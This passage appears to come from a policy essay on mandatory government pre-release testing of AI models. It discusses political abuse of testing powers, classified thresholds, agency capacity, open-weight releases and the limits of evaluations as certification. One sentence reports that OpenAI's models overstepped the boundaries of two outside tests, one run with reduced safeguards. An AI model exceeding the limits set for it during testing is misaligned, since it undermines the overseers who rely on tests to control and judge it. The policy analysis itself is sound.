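That power would also appeal to politicians. An official could hold back a model because its maker had criticised the president, or approve a favoured company's model before an election. The US administration restricted two Anthropic models in June and reportedly asked two companies to withhold models from an ally in September. Each step may have been justified, but outsiders saw little of the evidence for either. If a compulsory test used a classified threshold, a developer could not show that it had been treated unfairly, nor could the public show that a rival had been favoured. The law would at least have to make the government publish the threshold in general terms before testing and a short statement of the result afterwards. A court or an outside panel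 with security clearance could review the details.

Capacity is a more immediate obstacle. A body with $10 million a year and no permanent head could not reliably test every important release within 30 days. The law would also need a rule for missed deadlines. A hosted model could be released anyway, because the government can still act on a late finding. For open weights, it is safer to make the developer wait, but an understaffed agency could then block a release by doing nothing. A government that wanted this power would have to pay for enough testers to use it on time. It would also have no authority over developers abroad, so its own companies would wait while foreign ones published.

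More testing could also cause more accidents, because government testers can create risks just as private ones can. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had overstepped the boundaries of two outside tests, one of which was AISI's and used reduced safeguards. A government that made such tests compulsory would need secure places to run them as well as enough testers.

Before it was renamed in February 2025, AISI wrote that evaluation was too new to serve as "certification", meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. It said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out of a model nearly everything that a well-motivated attacker could. Methods have improved since then, but METR's difficulty measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that the warning still holds. In late 2026 the US centre was still collecting comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, due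 by 22 February 2027.

A test that finds a danger can justify delaying a release, even if passing the test cannot certify that a model is safe. AISI was working towards defining in advance which results would put a model above a threshold, as pre-registration also requires. A law could let a government tester stop a release on such a result. It could also state that passing the test is not official approval and that the developer remains liable for harm the model does.
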